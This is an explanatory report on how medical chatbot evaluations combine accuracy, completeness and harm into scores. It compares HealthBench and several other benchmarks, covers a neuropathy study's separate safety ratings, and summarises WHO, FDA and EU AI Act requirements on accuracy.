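Each rule ranks a different answer first. The answer that could burn the patient has the highest average because its completeness and charm outweigh the error. The pass mark excludes that answer, but the evasive one then ranks first because it contradicts nothing and reads better than the plain answer. The plain answer, which most doctors would probably choose, ranks first only under the harm score.

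Giving accuracy more weight in the average doesn't solve the problem. If the other two qualities share the remaining weight equally, the evasive answer overtakes the fluent one once accuracy has more than about 54% of the weight, and it stays ahead of the plain one at any weight below 100%. Also requiring a score of at least 4 for completeness works better, because only the plain answer would then pass.

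The harm score has the most sensible aim, but calculating it requires numbers that nobody has measured. The score also depends on who reads the answer. If many readers had no clinic to call, the evasive answer might lead to eight late treatments instead of five. Its score would then rise to 48, worse than the fluent answer's 40 if that stayed the same. In practice, clinicians would have to grade the likely harm by judgement, as they did in the neuropathy study.

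The four premises therefore support a pass mark based on danger more strongly than one based on factual consistency. An evaluator could fail any answer that contains a dangerous contradiction or leaves out something crucial, and score the rest on accuracy, completeness and clarity. The evaluator would still need to check for contradictions, because this can reveal dangerous errors that readers would miss.

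### How existing schemes weigh accuracy

HealthBench assigns each criterion to one of five axes. The shares in the table come from OpenAI's 2025 paper introducing the test, and the descriptions follow *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025).

| Axis | Share of criteria | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 39% | Whether the answer includes all the essential information |
| Accuracy | 33% | Whether it is correct and signals uncertainty where evidence is unclear |
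| Context awareness | 16% | Whether it suits the user and setting, and asks questions when necessary |
| Communication quality | 8% | Whether it is clear, well structured and easy to understand |
| Instruction following | 4% | Whether it does what the user asked without compromising safety |

Accuracy is thus a large part of the test but does not come first. Each criterion carries points, positive for good features and negative for bad ones:

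score = points for the criteria the answer meets ÷ all the positive points available

*CLR-voyance* (2026), a test of decisions about hospital patients, uses the same formula and limits each penalty to 10 points, so an answer's strengths can offset a dangerous error. For example, the criteria for one conversation might offer 40 positive points. An answer that earns 34 of them but loses 8 for a dangerous dose would score 65%, while a safe but less complete answer that earns 24 would score 60%.

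The scheme used by Sakib and colleagues gives factual consistency 25% of the weight, less than semantic similarity or the correct naming of medical terms (30% each). They kept the weight low because NLI classifiers label many accurate answers neutral, and a higher weight would penalise those answers too heavily. Despite its lower weight, factual consistency decided the ranking, because the models differed far more on it than on any other component. Gemini beat GPT-4 by 0.07 points overall, and factual consistency contributed 0.09 points in Gemini's favour. Without that component, Gemini would have come last of the three models.

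Some schemes have features that resemble a pass mark. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) divides its 30 criteria into 17 "safety gates" and 13 "effectiveness gates". Reviewers marked some dangers, such as giving codeine to a child, simply as safe or unsafe. But the final score is a weighted total, so failing a gate doesn't fail the model. OpenAI's o3 scored only 0.48 out of 1 on taking account of severe allergies, but its 0.96 on avoiding advice that discourages essential vaccinations could partly offset this. More serious situations carry up to five times the weight of routine ones, which limits how much one score can offset another.

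*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test, has a true cut-off that gives an answer no credit unless it meets at least 10 of the 30 criteria for its case. The cut-off applies to coverage rather than facts, so it would stop the evasive answer about the blister but might let the fluent one through. *LLMEval-Med* instead limits the score of an obviously dangerous answer, but still allows 4 out of 5 for one with minor errors that don't affect the main point. Combining this limit with the cut-off would come close to a pass mark for safety.

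### Separate ratings in the neuropathy study

Gu and colleagues had reviewers rate each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 and record separately whether it was unsafe. They didn't combine the two into one score because an incomplete answer can still be safe, and a largely correct one can be unsafe if it omits urgent advice or encourages patients to change their treatment without supervision.

The chatbots differed clearly in their accuracy ratings but not in their safety ratings. Median accuracy was 4.5 for ChatGPT and 3 for Doubao. Reviewers judged 3 of ChatGPT's 60 answers unsafe and 9 of Doubao's, but the 95% confidence intervals (about 2% to 14% and 8% to 26%) overlap, and a test across all five chatbots found no significant difference. The chatbots may still differ in safety, because 28 unsafe answers in total are too few to detect anything but a large gap.

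Even the most accurate chatbot gave some unsafe answers, so a high average accuracy score can't replace a safety check. Gu and colleagues classed 10 of the 28 unsafe answers as minor, 12 as moderate and 6 as major. The major ones included detailed instructions for prescribing opioids and overconfident advice about pregnancy. Their accuracy scale also covers completeness and relevance, so a score of 3 could mean that an answer contained a false claim or only that it left something out.

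*A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, a 2026 study of questions about vision loss from brain disease, kept its ratings more separate. Its accuracy score covered only whether the medical information was correct, and a low score did not reduce the scores for safety or clarity. *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation* came closer to setting a minimum standard for safety. Its researchers chose in advance whether an answer was safe as their main outcome, with accuracy as one of four other domains.

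Separate ratings give readers more information but leave them with the hardest decision. A clinic choosing between an accurate chatbot that gave three unsafe answers and a vaguer one that gave two still needs a rule for comparing the chatbots.

### What regulators require

The World Health Organization can only make recommendations. Its 2021 guidance on AI for health calls on designers to meet regulatory requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy in well-defined uses. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, the kind behind most current chatbots, advises developers to design them for well-defined tasks with the accuracy and reliability those tasks need. The 2024 guidance also recommends that governments require independent audits of widely used models after release, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate.

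In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Federal law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it is for health professionals who can independently review the basis of its recommendations. Software that gives such recommendations directly to patients doesn't qualify for the exemption. The maker of a regulated device generally has to show that it is reasonably safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The accuracy required depends on the intended use, so there is no general limit on how often answers may contradict reference sources.

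EU law also starts from the maker's intended purpose. The Medical Device Regulation requires medical software to perform reliably for that purpose. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, also explicitly requires high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Their instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it. For medical devices, these requirements apply from August 2027 at the earliest, and the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them.

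A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside the device rules in both places if its maker doesn't present it as a medical product. A disclaimer like the one in OpenAI's terms may not be enough to keep it outside those rules, because regulators can also consider how the company advertises it.

Even where the AI Act's accuracy duty applies, it doesn't prescribe a particular measure. A provider whose chatbot contradicts a guideline in 3% of its claims and 38% of its answers could declare only the 3%.
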